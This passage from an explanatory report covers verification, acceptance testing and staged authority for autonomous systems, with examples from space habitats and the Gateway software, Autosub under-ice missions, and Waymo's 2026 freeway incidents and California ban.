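If a crew can put out a fire in 6 minutes and permanent damage begins after 10, the margin is 0.4. A negative margin means the response is too late. The paper treats any margin below 1 as a failure, but this does not follow from the formula, since a margin of 1 would require an instant response. By the paper's standard, failures began when detection took more than 470 seconds and the fire spread at 1.04 millimetres per second.

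The runs also counted damage as permanent only once the air reached 350 kelvin, or 77°C. A simulated habitat could therefore pass after its air had become far too hot for people. Anyone using such a simulation to judge oversight should add a temperature limit for the crew.

More importantly, the researchers chose the range of detection times themselves. Their simulation can show what happens if detection takes 470 seconds, but not how long a real crew would take to detect a fire. Drills can measure that, and the simulation can then use the measured times to model fires too dangerous to start in a drill.

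### Verifying the Vehicle System Manager

The software also needs its own tests. *Application of Formal Methods to Design and Verification of Autonomous Space Systems* (Badger, 2026) explains that engineers typically test a spacecraft by running through its planned uses and a limited number of unusual cases. Gateway's Vehicle System Manager (VSM) needed more than that because it would make decisions on its own and share control with software in every module.

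Dabney, Rajagopal and Badger, in *Adding a Verification View for Autonomous Real-Time Architecture*, set out a verification plan that would run from the first requirements through the station's operating life. During development, the team wrote assume-guarantee contracts, which state what a program will do if certain conditions hold. For example, a contract might state that a life-support module will keep carbon dioxide below 3 mmHg as long as it receives 2 kilowatts of power. Engineers can then test VSM against the contract before the module's software is ready.

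They planned to check the contracts with model checking, in which a program explores every state that a simplified model of the software can reach. This can find faults that ordinary tests often miss, such as two programs each waiting for the other to act first. However, the number of states grows very quickly as tasks are added. If twenty parallel tasks can each be waiting, running, finished or failed, there are 4²⁰, or about a trillion, combinations.

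For whole mission timelines, the team therefore used random trials. A tool that Dabney and colleagues presented in March 2026 varies when tasks start, how long they take, how much power or other resources they use, and which commands fail. A program called R2U2 then checks for broken contracts, and the tool traces each violation back to the task that caused it. Because the simulation jumps from one event to the next, it can run much faster than the full flight software, which the team would use for only a few cases.

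Engineers can also make rare events more common in the trials. If a dangerous delay occurs once in 10,000 trials, running 1,000 gives only about a 10% chance of seeing it. If engineers raise its frequency to 1%, they can expect about ten examples, but they must correct for the change when estimating how often the timeline would fail in practice.

During flight, a streamlined set of checks would continue, including limit and trend monitors like those described earlier and some that project trends a short way ahead. Dabney and colleagues report that simple limits often cause trouble. On a SpaceX launch in November 2020, engineers had set a limit too strictly, so three heater sensors gave out-of-range readings even though the heaters were working. Checking every possible future on board would make such crude limits unnecessary, but it would take too much computing power.

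Under the plan, VSM's developers had only simplified versions of the other modules' software and would not test with the full versions until the final round. This gap would matter for any habitat with several suppliers. Contracts reduce the risk of finding problems late only if they describe the modules correctly. None of these methods tests whether an astronaut will understand what VSM is doing.

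### What a clean record proves

Suppose a crew passes every drill. If the true chance of failure is p and the drills are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with the record, known as the 95% upper bound. For all but small n, it is close to

p ≈ 3/n

| Drills without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Time needed at one drill a week |
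|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 10 weeks |
| 60 | 5% | 14 months |
| 300 | 1% | Nearly 6 years |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 58 years |

Sixty drills without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of one in 20. Drills alone cannot show that oversight is extremely reliable, so designers also need buffers and automatic safeguards that they can verify in other ways.

The bound also covers only the conditions the drills sampled. If 54 of the 60 drills took place during the day and six at night, the night-time failure rate could still be as high as 39%. Repeating one scenario with the same crew adds even less evidence, because they soon know the answer.

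With one failure, the team would need 93 drills in total to support a bound of 5%. They have to choose the number of drills beforehand. If they plan 59 and add 34 more only when one goes wrong, the system gets a second chance to pass, and the probability of passing one that really fails 5% of the time rises from about 5% to 7.5%.

### An acceptance test for a cabin leak

In the earlier example of a 1-square-centimetre hole in a 100-cubic-metre cabin, the crew have to start moving to the next module within 15 minutes and arrive within 25. That leaves the same 6-minute margin as before until the pressure falls to 70 kPa.

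The test takes place in a mock-up on the ground, where software feeds falling pressure readings to the displays. Fifteen four-person crews each face four leaks: one by day, one at night, one with a crew member working in another module, and one in which the software names the wrong module. They also face two false alarms from a broken sensor. The order is random, and nobody tells the crews how many alarms are real. Mission control's messages arrive with the delay expected on the mission.

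| Measure | Pass criterion |
|---|---|
| Time to notice | Somebody responds within 3 minutes of every leak |
| Correct diagnosis | The crew establish whether the leak is real before doing anything they cannot undo |
| Time to a safe state | Everyone is behind a closed hatch within 25 minutes in all 60 leaks |
| Needless interventions | No more than 10 evacuations in the 30 false alarms, and no irreversible action |
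| Recovery from a wrong intervention | Crews sent to the wrong module correct the mistake and still finish within 25 minutes |

The limit on needless evacuations is generous because an evacuation does little harm. Sixty successes would support a failure rate of at most about 5% for this mixture of leaks, or somewhat more because runs by the same crew are not fully independent. For night-time leaks alone, 15 successes would support a failure rate of at most about 18%. If there is a 1% chance of such a leak during a mission, a 5% failure rate would mean a disaster on one mission in 2,000. The people who approve the mission should decide before the test whether they can accept that risk.

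Testers should tell the crew only that the night-time leak drill will come at some point during a stay of several weeks, because a crew that knows the start time will be awake and near the hatch. On a real habitat, the displays still have to mark the alarm as simulated, so the drill can measure how fast people wake and move but not whether they would believe a real alarm. A mock-up on the ground can leave out the marking, as long as real emergencies there have a separate alarm.

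Designers tend to test the failures they have already thought about, so an independent team should study the habitat and write at least one scenario in secret. They might choose a hole a quarter of the size, hidden at first by a pressure controller with a 50 kg tank of air, like the one described earlier. The tank would last for over two hours, and the pressure would then take another two hours to fall to 70 kPa. Since there may be no written procedure that fits, the test should be passed if everyone reaches safety in time without making anything worse.

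### Results that should send the design back

If one crew is slow and the other 14 are comfortably within the limit, that crew may only need more practice. If three crews make the same mistake, the cause is probably the display or the procedure. More training might get those crews through the next test, but they could make the mistake again two years into a mission.

Designers should also rework the system if measured times exceed the time budget. Suppose crews start moving after 9 minutes in announced drills but after 19 in unannounced night drills, 4 minutes past the latest safe moment. The habitat then needs an earlier alarm, a nearer refuge or more automatic action. Relaxing the limit because the crews nearly met it would use up the margin meant for errors in the calculation.

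An irreversible action during a false alarm is a reason to redesign, even if nobody would have been hurt. The same is true of a wrong intervention that the crew cannot undo in time, and of a success that depended on help the crew will not have, such as a hint from the test staff or an answer from Earth that arrived without the normal communication delay.

After a redesign, the count of clean drills restarts at zero for everything the change could affect. For example, a new alarm resets the count for drills that test whether people wake up when it sounds, but a new hatch seal does not.

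## Planning safety over months and years

A crew that passes an acceptance test has shown what it can do with new equipment and recent training. It may then have to rely on the same arrangements for three years, while small risks add up and the equipment and the people change.

### How small risks accumulate

If a failure that nobody can recover from has a probability p of happening in any month, and the months are independent, the chance of at least one in n months is

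1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance per month | Over 12 months | Over 36 months | Over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 0.4% | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| 0.1% | 1.2% | 3.5% | 11% |
| 1% | 11% | 30% | 70% |

A 1% monthly risk of losing the crew adds up to about a 30% risk over a three-year Mars mission, even though it might look tolerable in a report on one month's operations. Designers should therefore set a limit for the whole mission first. If they can accept a 1% risk over 36 months, all the hazards together can contribute only about 0.03% a month.

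A monthly risk below 0.1% is too low to confirm by waiting. By the 3/n bound, that would take about 3,000 months, or 250 years, without a failure.

The formula also holds only if p stays the same. If p starts at 0.1% and grows by 5% a month as equipment wears, it reaches about 0.55% by the last month, and the total probability over 36 months is 9.2% instead of 3.5%. Reviewers who only check whether each month is much worse than the last would never raise an alarm.

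### How many spares to carry

Spare parts turn some unrecoverable failures into repairs. Suppose that a habitat's carbon dioxide remover has a valve that engineers expect to fail twice during a mission. If failures occur at random and at a steady rate, the number of failures follows a Poisson distribution:

P(k failures) = e^(−m) × mᵏ/k!

where m is the expected number. The crew run out if there are more failures than spares:

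| Spares carried | Chance of running out, two failures expected | Chance of running out, four failures expected |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5% | 37% |
| 6 | 0.5% | 11% |
| 9 | 0.005% | 0.8% |

If the valve's estimated failure rate is right, there is a more than 99% chance that six spares will be enough. If the valve fails twice as often as estimated, the chance of running out rises to 11%.

Experience on the ISS suggests that designers should take that possibility seriously. Russell and Klaus (2007), in *Maintenance, reliability and policies for orbital space station life support systems*, compared the maintenance time in the station's design documents with the time early crews spent. The largest overrun was about 60%, mainly because the documents had left out whole categories of work, but the air equipment also failed more often than its designers had expected. These figures measure crew time,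 so they do not show how inaccurate the expected failure rate was for any one part.

Uncertainty about the rate can matter more than bad luck. If engineers think there is a one-in-four chance that the valve's true rate is double their estimate, the overall chance of running out with six spares is

0.75 × 0.5% + 0.25 × 11% ≈ 3%

Nearly 90% of that risk comes from the possibility that the estimate is wrong. Testing the valve for longer before launch might therefore be worth more than another spare.

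The crew can also update the estimate during the mission. Suppose three valves fail in the first 12 months of a 36-month mission. That is about four times as likely at the doubled rate as at the original rate, so the probability that the rate has doubled rises from 25% to 58%. With three spares left for two years, the chance of running out is now about 18%. The third failure should therefore trigger a review, even though half the spares are left. A crew on a station near Earth could ask for more valves. A Mars crew would have to repair old ones, run the machine more gently, or find out why they fail.

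The more kinds of part a habitat has, the more likely it is to run out of spares for at least one of them. With 20 kinds, each with a 0.5% chance of running out, the chance of this is about 9%. If two of the 20 fail at twice the expected rate, it rises to 27%.

Using the same valve in two machines reduces the number of spares needed. With separate stocks, each machine would need six spares, or 12 in all. Nine shared spares give slightly better protection, because the two machines are unlikely to both need unusually many. However, a flaw in the valve's design would then affect both machines. More reliable parts would also reduce the number of spares, but Owens and de Weck (2016), in *Limitations of Reliability for Long-Endurance Human Spaceflight*, found that each further improvement takes more testing and saves less weight.

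### What changes after the acceptance test

Spares deal with parts that fail outright. Many other changes are gradual, and each needs a review of its own.

| What changes | Review that catches it | What should trigger the review |
|---|---|---|
| Wear | Measure buffers and actuators against their values at acceptance | A fixed date, or the loss of half a margin |
| Surroundings | Compare recent conditions with the operating envelope | A new season or site, or readings near a limit |
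| Software | Repeat the tests that the change could affect, and replay past failures | Every update, including changes to maps and data |
| Staff | Hold an unannounced drill with the people now on duty | A third of the team has changed |
| Reliance on the machine | Plant errors in plans, and time people working by hand | Reviewers approve plans faster or override them less often |

The figures in the table are suggestions, but people should choose some figure before the mission starts. Otherwise a busy team can always postpone the review.

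Wear is the easiest to plan for. The habitat battery described earlier lasts 70 minutes and has to cover a 55-minute eclipse. If it loses 1% of its capacity a month, half of its 15-minute margin will be gone after 11 months and all of it after two years. Reviews need to compare the battery's capacity with its original value, because a comparison with the previous month would show only a 1% drop each time.

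Surroundings can change faster than a fixed schedule allows for. In spring 2026 Waymo recalled cars that could drive into standing water on flooded roads. The US road-safety regulator reports that Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps while it worked on a remedy, and that all affected cars had these changes by 20 April (NHTSA, 2026). Waymo still had to suspend service in Atlanta and three Texas cities in May, partly because cars were driving into flooded areas, according to SFist's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Freeway Service After Weird Construction Zone Incident Goes Viral* (2026). Restrictions based on forecasts and maps protect a car only if those forecasts and maps show where the water is.

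A software update can create a fault in a machine that used to work. Waymo's school-bus recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), covered only software released between 20 August and 5 November 2025. Cars running it would stop for a bus and then set off again too early. Even thorough testing of the previous version would not have revealed this fault.

Drill results become weaker evidence of a team's readiness as the people who passed the drills leave. If a fifth of a ground team leaves each year, about half of the original members will remain at the end of a three-year mission. Replacements may know the procedures but not the reasons behind them, such as why a limit that looks too cautious was set at that level.

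Growing reliance is hard to notice because it looks like success. Reviewers who approve plans faster may have become more skilled, or they may have stopped reading the plans. Planting errors in some plans and checking whether reviewers catch them can show which has happened. Reliance also grows when a company adds machines without adding safeguards. Waymo's fleet grew from just over 1,500 cars in November 2025 to about 4,500 a year later, so a fault that would have appeared every three months in the smaller fleet would appear every month in the larger one. During the 2025 blackout, a confirmation rule that had worked for a small fleet left many cars waiting.

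### Under the ice by stages

Reviews of drift compare the present with the past. A machine entering unknown territory has no relevant record for comparison, so the people responsible have to estimate the risk from experience elsewhere and send it in gradually.

In February 2005 British scientists lost a robot submersible, Autosub2, beneath the Fimbul Ice Shelf in Antarctica. It had already returned from one mission there. An inquiry could not establish the cause of the loss with certainty because the vehicle was still under the ice.

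Its successor, Autosub3, was due to explore beneath the floating end of Pine Island Glacier in 2009. In *Risk Analysis for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Operations in Extreme Environments*, Brito, Griffiths and Challenor (2010) describe how they estimated the risk of losing it. They had a record of 63 faults and incidents from the vehicle's earlier use. A fault that is a nuisance in open water, where the vehicle can surface, may be fatal under an ice shelf, so they asked eight experts to judge how likely each one was to lead to the vehicle's loss.

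They then used these judgements to estimate survival by distance, adapting a method from medical statistics called the Kaplan-Meier estimator. It works roughly like this:

1. Put the past faults in order of how far into a mission each one happened.
2. For each fault, count the missions that had got at least that far. Call this number n.
3. Multiply the chance of survival so far by 1 − e/n, where e is the experts' probability that the fault would lead to a loss.

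Take an invented record of 20 missions with two faults. One happened 5 km into a mission, when all 20 were still running, and the other at 30 km, when ten were. If the experts think the early fault would cause a loss 80% of the time and the late one 20%, the chance of surviving a 40 km mission is

(1 − 0.8/20) × (1 − 0.2/10) ≈ 94%

Over four missions, the chance of losing the vehicle would be 22%.

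A trial run reduces this. Brito, Griffiths and their colleagues used such runs to expose early faults while people could still recover the vehicle. In the example, if the submersible first drives 10 km in open water, the early fault will happen there and not under the ice. The table shows the effect for experts with different opinions:

| Expert | Loss if the early fault occurs | Loss if the late fault occurs | Vehicle lost in four missions, no trial runs | Vehicle lost in four missions, with trial runs |
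|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 30% | 5% | 8% | 2% |
| Moderate | 80% | 20% | 22% | 8% |
| Pessimist | 95% | 50% | 33% | 19% |

The trial is worth making whichever expert is right, although it uses energy. The submersible described earlier, with a 10 kWh battery, would have to turn back at 45 km instead of 50.

Disagreement matters more when the owner has to decide whether to send the vehicle. An owner willing to accept a 10% chance of loss would send it based on the moderate's figures but not the pessimist's. Averaging the answers can mislead. If four experts put the chance of loss after a fault at 5% and the other four at 95%, the average is 50%, which none of them believes. The two groups may be making different assumptions about, for example, whether the vehicle could restart itself. In a 2012 study of another submersible, Brito, Griffiths and colleagues had the experts discuss their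 reasons and agree on a figure. Discussion can clear up misunderstandings, although a confident or senior expert may sway the others.

Autosub3 completed six missions under Pine Island Glacier in 2009, covering about 500 km beneath the ice. Its survival does not show which experts were right, because a vehicle would have a 55% chance of surviving six missions even at the pessimist's risk in the example, which is almost 10% per mission without a trial run.

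A trial in open water tests the vehicle, but the team can learn about the ice only by sending the vehicle under it. The team has to extend the distance gradually, for example from 5 km to 10 and then 20, and study the record of each trip before allowing the next, because an unexpected current is easier to survive at 5 km than at 20.

### Waymo's freeway service

Permission can also expand too early, as it did on American freeways. Waymo opened freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. Jacobs reported in *Waymo expands robotaxi service to freeways across San Francisco, LA, and Phoenix* that early-access users would get them before the general public. Waymo expanded in stages and withdrew quickly when things went wrong, but the same kind of failure still came back.

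Information about the events of spring and summer comes mainly from the company's own account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). For the autumn, *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* (Tiền Phong) summarises a later recall filing, and *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) gives the regulator's dates.

| Date | Event |
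|---|---|
| November 2025 | Freeway rides open in three regions |
| 11 and 19 April 2026 | In six events in Phoenix, cars drive past ramp-closure signs into planned work zones |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving, and then announces a pause |
| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 vehicles |
| 25 June | Freeway driving begins to resume |
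| 1 October to 6 November | Cars enter closed freeway lanes eight times |
| 6 November | A car tries to pass police who are slowing traffic, and Waymo narrows where its cars may drive |
| 9 November | Cars enter closed lanes three more times |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo from its freeways, and Waymo stops freeway rides nationwide |
| 19 November | Waymo files two recalls covering 4,488 vehicles |

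Elliot Slade was riding in one of Waymo's cars in May. In CBS News' *San Francisco man recalls being inside Waymo*, he says it sped up to 70 mph in a construction lane for roughly 20 seconds, long enough to cover about 600 metres at that speed. He could not reach anyone from the company until the car had left the freeway and pulled over. SFist reports that another of his videos showed a remote operator taking over beforehand. But Waymo told Senator Markey that its staff do not drive the cars, so the video may instead show a helper giving advice.

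The June remedy included new software meant to recognise work zones better, give them priority over other hazards, slow the car when it detected that it might be in one, and respond better to emergency vehicles there. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a work zone.

Remote help is of limited use to a car at full speed, as Andrew Hawkins, a journalist at The Verge, says in KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026). If a helper takes ten seconds to understand the scene and answer, a car travels over 300 metres at 70 mph, compared with 67 metres at 15 mph. The extra help therefore depends on the car slowing down first, which it does only if it has detected the work zone. The better response to emergency vehicles depended on the same detection, so a car that missed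 the closure could lose all three protections at once.

According to the filing, all driverless cars had the new software by 29 June. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported the return to freeways a month later, on 29 July. Waymo probably brought the service back gradually, which would explain the gap. On 14 August California's utilities commission, the CPUC (2026), approved a larger Waymo service area, and in September the company added freeways in Austin.

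On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to get past a traffic break, and an officer had to swerve in front of it to slow it down. In a traffic break, police cars weave slowly across all lanes with their lights on to hold back traffic, often so that people can work on the road ahead (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*).

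Waymo reacted that day by restricting where its cars could go, but it did not stop freeway driving. Three more cars entered closed lanes on 9 November. Stopping all freeway driving on 6 November would have prevented those three events, but riders would have had no freeway rides for a few days.

### The safety record and the regulator's reasons

Waymo can point to a strong safety record. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports the company's figures of 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. In *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, the Los Angeles Times found from federal data that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. Waymo says that none of the 11 closed-lane events in the autumn caused a collision or an injury, and calls them "largely isolated incidents".

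California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) found that Waymo's freeway service posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept driving into zones where people were working. It did not dispute the overall record. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the DMV also acted because the November incidents came after similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction and corrective action.

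Both sides can be right, because a rare hazard barely changes an average over all roads. Suppose one mile in 10,000 is in a freeway work zone, and Waymo's cars are ten times as dangerous there as human drivers. If they have 82% fewer injury crashes everywhere else, their overall reduction would still be about 81.9%. Road workers would bear almost all of the extra risk, but they couldn't see it in the average.

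The absence of collisions is also weak evidence. Even if the eleven harmless intrusions were independent, they would be consistent with a chance of collision as high as 24% per intrusion. They were probably not independent, because several happened on the same day.

Some of the evidence against Waymo is just as weak. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo cars were in 536 of the 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes recorded in California in 2026 up to 19 November. But Waymo also does most of the driverless driving there, and a crash count does not show who was at fault. The ban also creates risk by moving trips from freeways to streets with junctions and pedestrians.

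The DMV limited its order to freeways, whereas in 2023 it had suspended Cruise's driverless permits altogether. A regulator that can withdraw part of a permission can act earlier, because it does not have to shut down the whole service.

As of late November 2026 the ban was still in force, and the DMV had given no date for lifting it. Hawkins told KJZZ that Waymo had already sent its fleet updates for these exact problems. But according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, Waymo itself said it was still working on the remedy for closed lanes and had finished only the update for the recall over police directing traffic by hand. In May a car had stopped for an officer, lost sight of the officer behind crossing traffic, and then moved off and hit another vehicle.

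### When a fix counts as proven

Waymo's June remedy looked reasonable, and it may have seemed to work for a while. The first intrusion in the November recall was on 1 October. If there were no earlier ones after freeway driving resumed on 25 June, the company had gone 98 days without an intrusion.

The strength of the evidence for the fix depends on how many closures the cars encountered, not how many days passed. Suppose that before the fix, cars drove into one in every 500 closures they encountered. If they then encountered 300 closures in 98 days, they would have a 55% chance of driving into none of them even if the fix had done nothing. They would need about 1,500 encounters without driving into a closure before chance became an unlikely explanation. Seven cars passing the same cones on the same day are closer to one encounter than to seven, so the company should count separate closures.

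Mileage requirements have the same weakness. California's new rules require 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before a company can apply to deploy light vehicles (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). If a car meets a freeway closure every 1,000 miles, it will meet only 50 in 50,000 miles. A car that handled all 50 correctly could still drive into 6% of closures over the long run. Waymo says its cars safely navigate construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, but that figure does not separate freeways from city streets.

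The encounters also have to vary. In April the cars missed signs on ramps, in May they drove between cones, and in the autumn they misread lanes that cones, patrol cars or work vehicles had closed. Each remedy may have fixed only the examples that prompted it. Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?* summarises Philip Koopman's view, given in an interview with The Verge, that Waymo has struggled with details such as a gap between two cones since it moved to software that learns driving from examples instead of following written rules. If he is right, a test should include layouts that the developers have never used for training.

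In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether Waymo's 2025 software update had failed to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing lights. Most of the violations came after Waymo had said the fix was in place. Even after an update is installed, only later encounters can show whether it solved the problem.

A fix should therefore count as proven when the machine has handled enough new and varied cases to make luck an unlikely explanation, and when somebody other than its developer has checked the count. Until then, permission can return in steps. For freeways, the steps might look like this:

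| Stage | Evidence needed to move on | What sends the fleet back |
|---|---|---|
| Trained driver at the wheel | 1,500 separate closures, with no need for the driver to prevent an entry | Any such need restarts the count |
| A few driverless cars in one region, avoiding known closures | 500 unplanned closures handled correctly | One entry into a closed lane |
| All cars in that region | Three months, including a season with heavy roadworks | One entry into a closed lane |
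| Other regions | A shorter trial in each, since signs and layouts differ | One entry anywhere stops all regions until people know the cause |

Sending driverless cars out without passengers would not be a useful extra stage, because the people most at risk are working on the road.

One entry is a strict trigger, so a system that is good enough will sometimes be pulled back. With a true rate of one in 5,000, the fleet would still have a 10% chance of failing the 500-closure stage. That risk is reasonable if pulling the system back only means slower travel, and less reasonable if withdrawal is itself dangerous. The company and the regulator should settle the trigger before the service opens, when neither is under pressure from waiting passengers.

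They also need a way to withdraw permission quickly. Under rules that California approved in April 2026, emergency officials can order a company to keep its cars out of an area, and the cars must comply within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. That is fast enough to protect an overnight work site, but a car at 70 mph travels nearly 4 km in two minutes, so the order cannot protect an officer who has just stepped onto the road.

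A habitat's software could gain authority in similar steps, for example by running the air system for an hour while somebody watches, then for a night, then for a week. Withdrawing that authority is harder, because the habitat can't be taken out of service. The crew would have to run the air system themselves, so the software should get more authority only while they still practise the work it does.
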